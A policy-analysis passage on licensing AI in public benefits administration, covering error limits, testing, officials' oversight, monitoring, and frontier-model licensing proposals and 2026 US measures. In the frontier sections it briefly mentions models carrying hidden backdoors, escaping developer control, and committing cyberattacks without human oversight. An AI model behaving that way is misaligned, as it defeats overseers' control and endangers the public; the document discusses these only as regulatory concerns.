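Malgieri and Pasquale note that France used to require approval from its data protection authority for certain risky uses of personal data. These included some automated processing that led to decisions about people's social and economic conditions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, ended the general practice and made organisations assess the risks themselves. According to its preamble, the old duty to notify authorities of data processing had created costs without always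 improving protection. That is evidence against a wide scheme that collects forms, but weaker evidence against a narrow one in which officials examine a few dangerous systems.

### Whether the harm is serious enough

The case for licensing begins with the claim that AI systems used in public services can do serious harm. Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal showed that some of them can. But most AI in government is harmless by comparison, and some lawyers think even the EU's existing rules go too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the recent amendments mainly bought time.

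Licensing could be limited to the worst cases, but regulators would need a way to identify them. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest, as one possibility, requiring proof once a system affects more than a million people. The claims application would take five years to reach that number, even if every claim came from a different person. Robodebt, with about 433,000 victims, might never have reached it. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that a small company's system can be very dangerous, so they prefer lighter duties for small providers to an exemption. For public services, it would be better to base the decision on what the system can take away from people, regardless of the provider's size.

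### Whether courts and regulators can put it right later

A second premise is that the harm is hard to undo and hard for the person affected to prove. Someone who loses a benefit may fall behind on rent long before a court hears the case. The software may also be too opaque for them to show what went wrong. Under Robodebt, claimants were even expected to disprove the debt with old payslips.

A law could fix the last problem without licensing by requiring the government to prove each debt or refusal with evidence about that person, and to cancel the decision if it cannot. This would help people who appeal but do little for the many who pay or give up, so it would work better as an addition to prior review than as a replacement for it.

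Dependence on a system is a stronger reason to act early. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale defend both decisions but point out that many users suffered distress when the services disappeared. The harm could be worse at a benefits agency. If the agency has cut its staff from 125 officials to 21 and a regulator then finds a fault, switching the system off would leave thousands of people waiting for money, so the regulator might well leave it running. The regulator could refuse approval before launch without disrupting those payments.

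### Whether reviewers would find the fault

Review before deployment is useful only if it finds problems. A competent reviewer would probably have noticed that the Dutch model used nationality, and testing Robodebt on a few invented claimants would have exposed its faulty arithmetic. Reviewers would find it harder to predict how officials will treat a system's recommendations after using it for six months.

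The system can also change after approval. Malgieri and Pasquale cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT became much worse at identifying prime numbers, as an example of how fragile AI can be. Such changes are a problem for their licensing proposal, because a licence is based on the version that the authority examined. Renewals and audits reduce the problem, and so would requiring the provider to report every change of model.

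Staffing is the harder objection. The high-impact uses in the US inventory would need about 40 reviewers who understand statistics, administrative law and benefits, and AI companies can pay them far more than a regulator can. Malgieri and Pasquale point to the FDA, which gets part of its budget from fees on drug companies. But fees don't increase the supply of experts, and when the applicant is a public agency, they only move money between public budgets. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that someone still has to estimate the resources their scheme would need. An authority with five reviewers should learn to license five or ten kinds of system properly before it takes on a hundred.

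### Whether the delay costs less than the harm

Suppose that the claims application would let the agency decide each claim four weeks sooner, and that half of all claims are valid. A licence that takes six months would keep 50,000 people with valid claims waiting four weeks longer, a total of 200,000 weeks. Suppose also that the application has a fault that wrongly refuses 1% of all claims, or 2,000 people a year. If nobody notices for two years and each person goes 50 weeks without the benefit, the total is also 200,000 weeks.

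The two sides therefore balance only if the review is certain to prevent this harm. If there is a one-in-four chance that the fault exists and the reviewers find it, the review saves 50,000 weeks on average and is worth a delay of about six and a half weeks. This calculation probably undervalues licensing, because a year without income does more damage than a back-dated payment that arrives a month late. But it shows that slow reviews can hurt the people they are meant to protect.

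By contrast, a six-month delay to Robodebt would only have made the Australian government wait longer for some payments, most of which it had no right to collect. Licensing is easiest to defend for systems that, like Robodebt, take something away from people.

The agency could use the same distinction to reach a compromise on the claims application, letting the software propose awards immediately but requiring a licence before it may propose refusals. If the software recommended an award in half of all cases, officials could spend ten minutes on each of those and an hour on each of the rest. That would take about 73 officials, compared with 125 without the software. Some wrong awards would get through, and the agency would have to avoid later treating them as debts owed by the claimants.

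### Capture, and governments that license themselves

Large companies can benefit from licensing because they spread its cost over more customers. If a licence application costs €500,000, a vendor with 50 public clients pays €10,000 per client, while a new vendor with one client pays the whole amount for that client. Malgieri and Pasquale are encouraged that some leading AI developers support licensing, but this support may equally be a warning that licensing would favour those developers. Lower fees for small vendors and published criteria would help, and the EU already allows smaller companies simpler paperwork. The authority should not lower the standard itself, because a wrongful refusal harms a claimant just as much when the system comes from a small vendor.

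A government's own systems raise a different problem, because the applicant and the authority may answer to the same ministers. The EU has this problem with biometric systems for police and immigration authorities, because a market surveillance authority, rather than a private notified body, carries out any outside assessment they need. In the United States, the agency's own officials decide. EU member states may also choose how far to fine their public bodies under the AI Act, and any fine on an agency is paid from public money.

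The Australian government ignored its own lawyers over Robodebt, so an internal check may achieve little. A licence from an authority that deferred to ministers could have made things worse by helping them defend the scheme. The power to refuse a licence is useful only if it belongs to a body that the minister responsible for the system cannot direct or dismiss. That body should publish its reasons, and claimants' organisations should be able to challenge a licence in court.

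In the United States, licensing private AI could also face free-speech objections, which Malgieri and Pasquale answer by comparing licensing to parade permits. These objections matter less for AI used in public services, because a government is free to limit the software it uses on its own citizens.

Together, the arguments support licences for a small group of public systems and lighter forms of control for the rest. Most systems will need more than one form. For instance, the hosted model behind the claims application needs strict contract terms whether or not the application needs a licence.

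| Form | Conditions in which it works best | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The system can take money, liberty or legal status from many people, delay costs little, and an independent authority has enough expert staff | Software that calculates and raises benefit debts |
| Outside certification | Experts agree on what to measure, many agencies buy the same product, and there are enough independent assessors | Face matching at border gates |
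| Self-assessment | Errors are easy to notice and reverse, clear standards exist, and a regulator inspects some providers each year | Software that puts applications in order of arrival and completeness |
| Internal approval | The stakes are modest, the reviewer is independent of the project, and the agency publishes its waivers | A small trial of a tool that summarises files for officials who still read them |
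| Registration | The government does not know what its agencies use, or outsiders need to check exemptions | Every automated system that a benefits agency uses on claimants |
| Purchasing rules | The supplier is abroad, the buyer has bargaining power, and the main concerns are data, unannounced changes and switching supplier | The hosted language model behind the claims application |

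## Testing a system before approval and supervising it afterwards

Whichever form of permission a government chooses, an examiner has to find out whether the system is good enough. The examiner may work for a licensing authority, an outside assessor or the agency using the system. For the benefits agency's claims application, the examiner has to decide which errors are tolerable, test the application for errors, and keep checking it for as long as the agency uses it.

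### Setting the tolerable error

The claims application can wrongly propose an award, wrongly propose a refusal, or ask for evidence that the claimant has already sent. Wrongful awards and wrongful refusals need separate limits, because a wrongful award costs the state money, whereas a wrongful refusal can lead to a disabled person losing their home. If wrongful refusals must stay below 1% of all claims, there could still be almost 2,000 of them among 200,000 claims a year. Ministers should have to approve that number openly, because testing cannot establish whether it is acceptable.

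The examiner also needs to know how often officials make the same mistake without the application. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite estimates that 44% of refusals of US food stamps are incorrect and that error rates in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system range from 20% to 40%. If the agency's officials now wrongly refuse 3% of claims, a limit of 1% would exclude an application that cuts that rate to 1.5%.

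### Testing on past claims

The examiner draws closed claims at random and makes sure that the vendor has never seen them. Two experts decide each claim independently, and a third settles any disagreement. The examiner uses their decisions as the answer key because some of the agency's original decisions were wrong. The system then processes the same claims, and the examiner counts the valid ones it would refuse.

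An examiner who checks 299 randomly drawn claims and finds no wrongful refusals can say with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongful refusals is below 1%. If the rate were 1%, each claim would have a 99% chance of not being a wrongful refusal, and the chance of finding none in 299 claims would be 0.99 to the power 299, which is just under 0.05. To allow for one wrongful refusal, the examiner needs to check 473 claims, and has to choose between the two tests before seeing any results.

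The smaller test, of 299 claims, often fails good systems. A system that wrongly refuses 0.5% of claims, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. A limit of 0.1% would require a test of 2,995 claims without an error. Testing mainly takes up experts' time. If two experts each spend an hour on every file, checking 299 claims takes about 600 hours.

The test files should be as messy as real ones. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot built for caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for food stamps. It got 85% of multiple-choice questions right, but only 76% when it had to answer the same questions in its own words. An examiner who tested the claims application on neatly typed summaries would learn little about how well it reads a bad scan of a doctor's handwriting.

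### Testing each group separately

An average can hide serious harm to a minority. If people with mental illness make 10% of all claims, and the application wrongly refuses 5% of their claims and 0.5% of the rest, the overall rate of wrongful refusals is 0.95%, which is within the limit. The examiner therefore needs 299 claims from each group. Testing five groups requires 1,495 claims and about 3,000 hours of expert time, nearly a year's work for two officials.

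Testing how a system performs for different groups requires sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The EU's Digital Omnibus lets providers and deployers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias if other data would not work. They must restrict access to it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

The examiner must also choose what to compare. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The table shows results for the model's first version.

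| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. If the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot make all these measures equal across groups. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the claims application, the most useful comparison is the share of valid claims refused in each group, since that is the risk an entitled claimant faces.

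Amsterdam then changed how much weight each past case had in training, which removed most of the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. A provider that corrects a bias against one group therefore has to test the system again for bias against all the others.

### Testing officials and the application together

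Suppose the application wrongly proposes refusing 3% of claims, or 6,000 a year. Officials would have to catch more than two-thirds of these mistakes to bring wrongful refusals below 1% of claims. The evidence on whether they would is mixed.

Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about food-stamp rules. Of the caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw chatbot suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Those who worked alone answered 49% correctly, compared with 76% for those with a nearly perfect chatbot. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a suggestion and below 19% with a wrong one. On the easy questions among these, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers also could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, as their ratings had almost no correlation with its accuracy.

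Discriminatory advice is also hard to catch. In an experiment for the European Commission, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with the help of AI. They followed discriminatory AI as often as AI designed to be fair. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to correct deliberately inaccurate marks. When the original mark was too harsh, the experts' revised mark was 22% further from the right one if the original was labelled as AI's. Staff at a benefits agency might likewise be worse at correcting a wrongful refusal if AI recommended it.

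Officials may be less likely to rely too much on AI when doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI and four in which they did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Three of the nine tested experts on realistic work and found much weaker effects, and all four studies that found no overreliance also used experts on suitable tasks.

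Officials can also ignore a system or use it in unexpected ways. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each person would be out of work, aiming to direct more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in the intended way.

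Since the results vary so much, the examiner should measure how the agency's own officials perform. One way is to plant wrongful refusals among closed claims and give officials the ten minutes per file they get at work. If they catch 80 of 100, their true detection rate is probably between about 71% and 87%, which is just enough for an application with a 3% error rate. If they catch 50, the agency needs a better application or more officials.

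The application's design may also help. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative" AI, which sets out evidence for and against possible answers, with people reporting illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, users were 28 percentage points more likely to choose the correct legal provision than with a conventional AI that explained its recommendation. The claims application could show the evidence for and against each legal criterion without proposing a decision. Reviewing a file this way might take more than ten minutes, so the examiner should test it with realistic workloads.

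### Running a limited trial

Even good tests on past claims can mislead. Magesh and colleagues ran a trial with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials drafted follow-up questions for past claims, with an AI tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight found the tool useful. Reviewers who did not know who wrote each draft compared the AI's own drafts with the questions originally sent. They preferred the AI's drafts in 54% of comparisons and the original questions in 31%.

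During the trial, the drafts that officials wrote with the tool were no better on average than the ones they wrote without it. The tool saved them an average of only four seconds, which could have been chance. Both sets of drafts may have been better than the old files because these officials were unusually skilled, or because they took more care in a trial and had no backlog. Many agencies would have compared drafts written with the tool only with old files, wrongly attributed the improvement to the AI, and bought the tool.

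When Amsterdam used the corrected version of Smart Check on all incoming applications between June and August 2023, the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The model led to more investigations but was barely any better at finding applications that needed one. The city had listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages in its public register of algorithms. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project. The city shelved the model that November. The pilot revealed these problems, which is a good argument for running one, but because the model had completely replaced the old process, nobody could compare the two over the same months.

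The benefits agency should therefore assign claims at random to officials with and without the application. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 claims in each group. It receives that many in little more than a week, but experts who spent an hour on each claim would need 4,600 hours to check them. Spreading the trial over six months would be better, because officials may become less careful as they get used to the application. To protect claimants, the agency should not send any refusal until an expert has confirmed it.

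### When the model changes

An approval should specify what the examiner tested, including the version of the model, the vendor's instructions to it, the number of officials and their time per file. The model is the hardest of these to keep constant. For example, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had to switch to GPT-5 for its second experiment because GPT-4.5 was no longer supported. If a hosted model changes every four months and a licence takes six, each version will be out of date before the authority approves it.

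Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count. It is less clear whether a vendor can plan for a new model in the same way. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a vendor that replaces the model in a recruitment system and significantly changes its accuracy. CERRE concludes that whether this change is substantial depends on what the first assessment anticipated, and asks for clearer guidance. A benefits vendor assesses itself, so it would also be the first to judge whether its own update is substantial.

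| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Version locking | The agency keeps the tested version until the examiner approves another | The developer may retire that version, and its faults remain |
| Re-testing after set changes | A new model, new instructions or a new safety filter triggers the tests again | Tests take time, and the developer may not announce a change |
| Change plan approved in advance | The provider lists the changes it expects, how it will test them and which results would stop a release | A vague plan lets the provider approve almost anything |

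Medical device regulators use change plans. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve one along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Change plans work best for narrow changes, such as retraining on newer scans of the same kind, whereas replacing one general-purpose language model with another can change almost everything the claims application does.

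A planned change to one system can also cause problems in others that use its output. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system's risk score feeds into others that suggest anaesthetic doses and monitor for complications. An update that follows an approved plan makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the other systems were tuned to the old scores and may now perform worse. At the benefits agency, a change in how the application summarises evidence could affect a separate system that selects claims for fraud checks.

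The best arrangement for the claims application is probably to lock the version, require a new test for each replacement, and allow a change plan only for small adjustments. The contract should require the developer to keep the old version available for several months after announcing its retirement. Agencies can lock an open-weight model for as long as they like, but they must still fix security flaws in the software around it.

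Re-testing costs less than the first test, because the experts' answers remain valid until the benefit rules change. The examiner should keep the files secret and replace some of them each time, or vendors will learn to pass the test. Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass by luck. If the agency tested 15 versions over five years and each wrongly refused exactly 1% of claims, the chance of at least one passing the 299-claim test would be over 50%.

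### Monitoring and reporting incidents

To monitor the application, experts who cannot see its proposals could re-read 50 randomly chosen refusals a week. Appeals are a poor way to monitor it because many people who lose a benefit never appeal. If the agency refuses about half of all claims and wrongly refuses 1% of all claims, then 2% of refusals are wrong, and the experts should find about 13 wrongful refusals in three months. If the agency investigates whenever they find 20 or more in a quarter, it will have a false alarm about once in 25 quarters and about a nine in ten chance of noticing within a quarter that the rate has doubled. At an hour per file, the reviews would require fewer than two officials.

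But by the end of that quarter, the agency would have wrongly refused about 1,000 people. It also needs faster warnings, such as a sudden rise in claims marked "incomplete" or in refusals for one group. To detect an unannounced change, the vendor could run the same few hundred test files through the hosted model every night and compare the answers. If the answers changed, the examiner would then need to test whether the new version is worse.

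EU law requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Omnibus dropped a planned compulsory template for their monitoring plans. The European Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires providers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between their system and the incident. They normally have at most 15 days after they or the deployer learn of the incident, but only 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The authority must then act within seven days. The whole process can therefore take 22 days, which is a long time for a benefits agency that would decide about 12,000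 claims in that period.

The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. This rule preserves evidence, but it is hard to apply to a hosted model because the developer could change the model before the vendor knows about the incident. The vendor should therefore keep a record of every input, output and version number.

Many wrongful refusals might never count as serious incidents. The definition includes death, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A pattern of refusing people with mental illness might qualify, but a single misread report probably would not. An error that an official catches in time also causes no reportable harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that developers of frontier models should report some near misses, and suggests that people who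 report should be protected from sanctions, as in aviation. Both ideas would also suit benefits systems. An agency could make monthly reports of caught errors a condition of using the application, and promise not to discipline officials who admit to missing an error.

### Suspending a system without stopping payments

The AI Act requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Regulators can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Because deployers and regulators may hesitate to stop a system that people depend on, the approval should set out which results lead to suspension, who decides, and how the agency will keep paying claimants.

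The agency can sometimes deal with a fault without suspending the whole system. If the fault affects only refusals, the application can keep proposing awards while officials read the other files themselves. If the fault began with an update, the vendor can return to the previous approved version, as long as the developer still offers it. The agency must suspend the whole system when nobody knows the cause or when the fault also affects the summaries.

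The number of officials matters most in a full suspension. If 21 officials had to read every file in full, more than 13,000 people would be waiting after four weeks, compared with about 6,700 if there were 73 officials. The agency could reduce the harm by making provisional payments to people who have waited longest and by borrowing trained staff from other offices. But staff who have only checked the application's proposals may not know how to assess a claim from the start. The approval could require a minimum number of officials, regular practice at deciding claims by hand, and one week a year without the application. This preparation would also help if a foreign order cut off the model.

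After suspending the application, the agency still has to find the people it wrongly refused. If the fault lasted three months, there would be about 25,000 refusals to review. At an hour each, that would take 16 officials a year. Good records would make this much quicker. If the logs show that the fault began with a particular version and affected only scanned psychiatric reports, the agency can reopen those claims first and pay what it owes without waiting for anyone to appeal.

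## Proposals and practice in licensing frontier models

The tests in the previous section each examine one application in one use. They would not reveal whether the language model behind the claims application could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, because a benefits examiner has no reason to check for that. Some researchers and politicians therefore want to require developers to get a second licence, for the frontier model itself, before releasing it. US law has no such requirement. But in 2026 the US government began to review the most capable models before the public could use them, and critics argue that this amounts to licensing.

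### What each licence can catch

| Fault | Licence for the claims application | Licence for the model |
|---|---|---|
| The application misses diagnoses in scanned reports | Yes | No, because nobody tests the model on disability claims |
| The agency has too few officials to check proposals | Yes | No |
| The model can find and exploit software flaws | No | Yes, if the tests cover hacking |
| Thieves could steal the model's weights | No | Yes, if the licence sets security conditions |
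| The developer loses control of the model before release | No | Only if the licence covers development as well as release |
| The model contains a hidden backdoor | Only by luck | Perhaps, if examiners can study the weights and training records |

A model licence is most useful for open-weight models, because a dangerous one can be stopped only before publication. A licence could also save work, because one examiner could check the security of a model that fifty agencies use. But passing that check would not be evidence that the model reads medical reports well.

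### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards.

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set out the reasoning. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that abilities spread quickly through theft, copying and publication. It proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a licence to release a model, and possibly to train one.

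In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would have required companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop either sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as face recognition. Congress did not enact it.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a review that works like this:

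1. Several agencies build classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
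4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure before attackers get hold of it.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The trade publication TechTarget reported that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access. The law firm analysis *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) calls the final version voluntary in form, but notes that it sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

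The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model with ordinary hacking skills and a dangerous knowledge of biology. The order also directs officials to decide which models are powerful enough to review, but it does not specify which results should make them object to a release.

### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before the framework existed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that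 the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

The public therefore got access 12 days after trusted partners did. That wait was short, but the order does not mention any wait at this stage. Its 30 days run before trusted partners receive a model. A developer reading the order in June could not have predicted the later delay or known when it would end.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

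The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to any state that depends on American AI. For example, if an examiner in the benefits agency's country wanted to test a new model before the vendor switched to it, the examiner could not find out whether the developer was allowed to share it.

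On 29 September Trump and six companies signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published these:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
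|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an odd order, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for an auditor to check, and each company writes its own standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

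### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that a series of steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government decides which models to review, helps choose who gets them early, and influenced when the public got access to GPT-5.6. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. The think tank infers that OpenAI noticed, and that a request from officials who have just done this is hard to refuse.

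The administration's answer is that the order makes the review voluntary and rules out a licensing requirement. The administration is right under a strict definition of a licence, because no published rule would have made it illegal for OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June.

There is some evidence of pressure, but it is limited. OpenAI's statement shows that the company agreed to a government request, but not what it feared. The company may also have wanted to protect its government contracts, or it may have thought the caution sensible. TechTarget suggests that businesses working with federal agencies may find the review an unofficial requirement. One delay of 12 days does not show how the government would treat a developer that refused.

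Still, the practice has one of the main effects of a licence, since a developer waited for officials to approve a model's release, but it lacks the usual protections. A company that applies for a formal licence can normally read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date, demand reasons and go to court. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer still waiting for approval would have nothing to appeal. Calling the system voluntary makes this worse, because courts review government decisions more readily than government requests.

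### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress would replace informal requests with written rules, with duties that increase with the developer's size. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan.

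| Class | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold, or has begun to | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, pay for a yearly audit, and file a yearly disclosure statement |
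| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed auditor for continuous assessment, with a report at least every six months |

This bill licenses only auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Large developers only have to register, in the sense used earlier. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it because a model is unsafe.

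The Secretary of Commerce could stop a model only by finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition would not cover a benefits agency wrongly refusing thousands of claims.

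The procedure has several stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect at once.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, which needs written findings and is renewable.
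4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs.

Until a final order exists, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order, so if the Secretary let a provisional order lapse on day 45, the developer might never get an ordinary court hearing about it. Those 45 days are almost four times as long as the public waited for GPT-5.6.

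An order would also affect public services. If it suspended all use of the model behind the claims application, and the agency's 21 officials had to read every file in full, the backlog would reach about 21,000 claims in 45 days and about 64,000 after another 90. The bill does not require the Secretary to consider benefits agencies, but it lets the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, so an order aimed at hacking could exempt those agencies.

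This procedure would be the only way for the executive to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would prevent a government from repeating the June export directive for the same reason, though it might be able to avoid the rule by giving a different reason.

Under the size classes, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not even count as "large", because it would have too little revenue. It would escape the audits, although an emergency order could still reach it. Officials may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but may not lower them, so they could not respond if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

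The most useful part of the bill for an agency that uses a frontier model may be the report required on each new model. The report must list the supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions, which would help the benefits agency check whether its vendor is using the model as the developer intends. But a developer would have to report later changes only if they required a new assessment of catastrophic risk, which would probably not cover a safety filter that began rejecting psychiatric reports.

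### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI no longer proposes the licensing agency that Altman described in 2023. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to require an evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with developers, would conduct the evaluations once it had enough experts, funding and secure computers. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

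If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. US drug law had the same default before 1962, but it matters less here because CAISI could not refuse a model anyway. The public would lose the published evaluation, most often when many companies released models at once.

The blueprint is stricter about government use. OpenAI wants federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government computers unless they have gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that rely on unevaluated frontier models for sensitive work. For companies that sell to government, this requirement would work much like a licence. It would also suit OpenAI, because CAISI would routinely evaluate its models. A foreign developer of an open-weight model might never apply for evaluation. An agency that wanted to run the model on its own computers would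 then need some way to request an evaluation itself.

### Regulating companies, and private certification

Both designs depend to some extent on release, but much of the danger may come earlier. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead to regulate the companies that do the most advanced work, identified for instance by how much they spend on AI research. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in 2025. A rule tied to a model's training compute can miss a smaller model that is just as capable. It also does little to address how a company guards its secrets or uses unreleased models internally.

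The argument for a company-based approach has become stronger since then. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted to add rules on containing models to the act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A licence that applies only at release cannot prevent a model from escaping while its developer is still testing it. The FRONTIER Act partly adopts the company-based approach, since its heavier duties depend on revenue and spending and cover internal use. However, a small company with a dangerous model may fall outside the rules.

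Ball has also proposed private certification, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to write standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government could withdraw a negligent certifier's licence.

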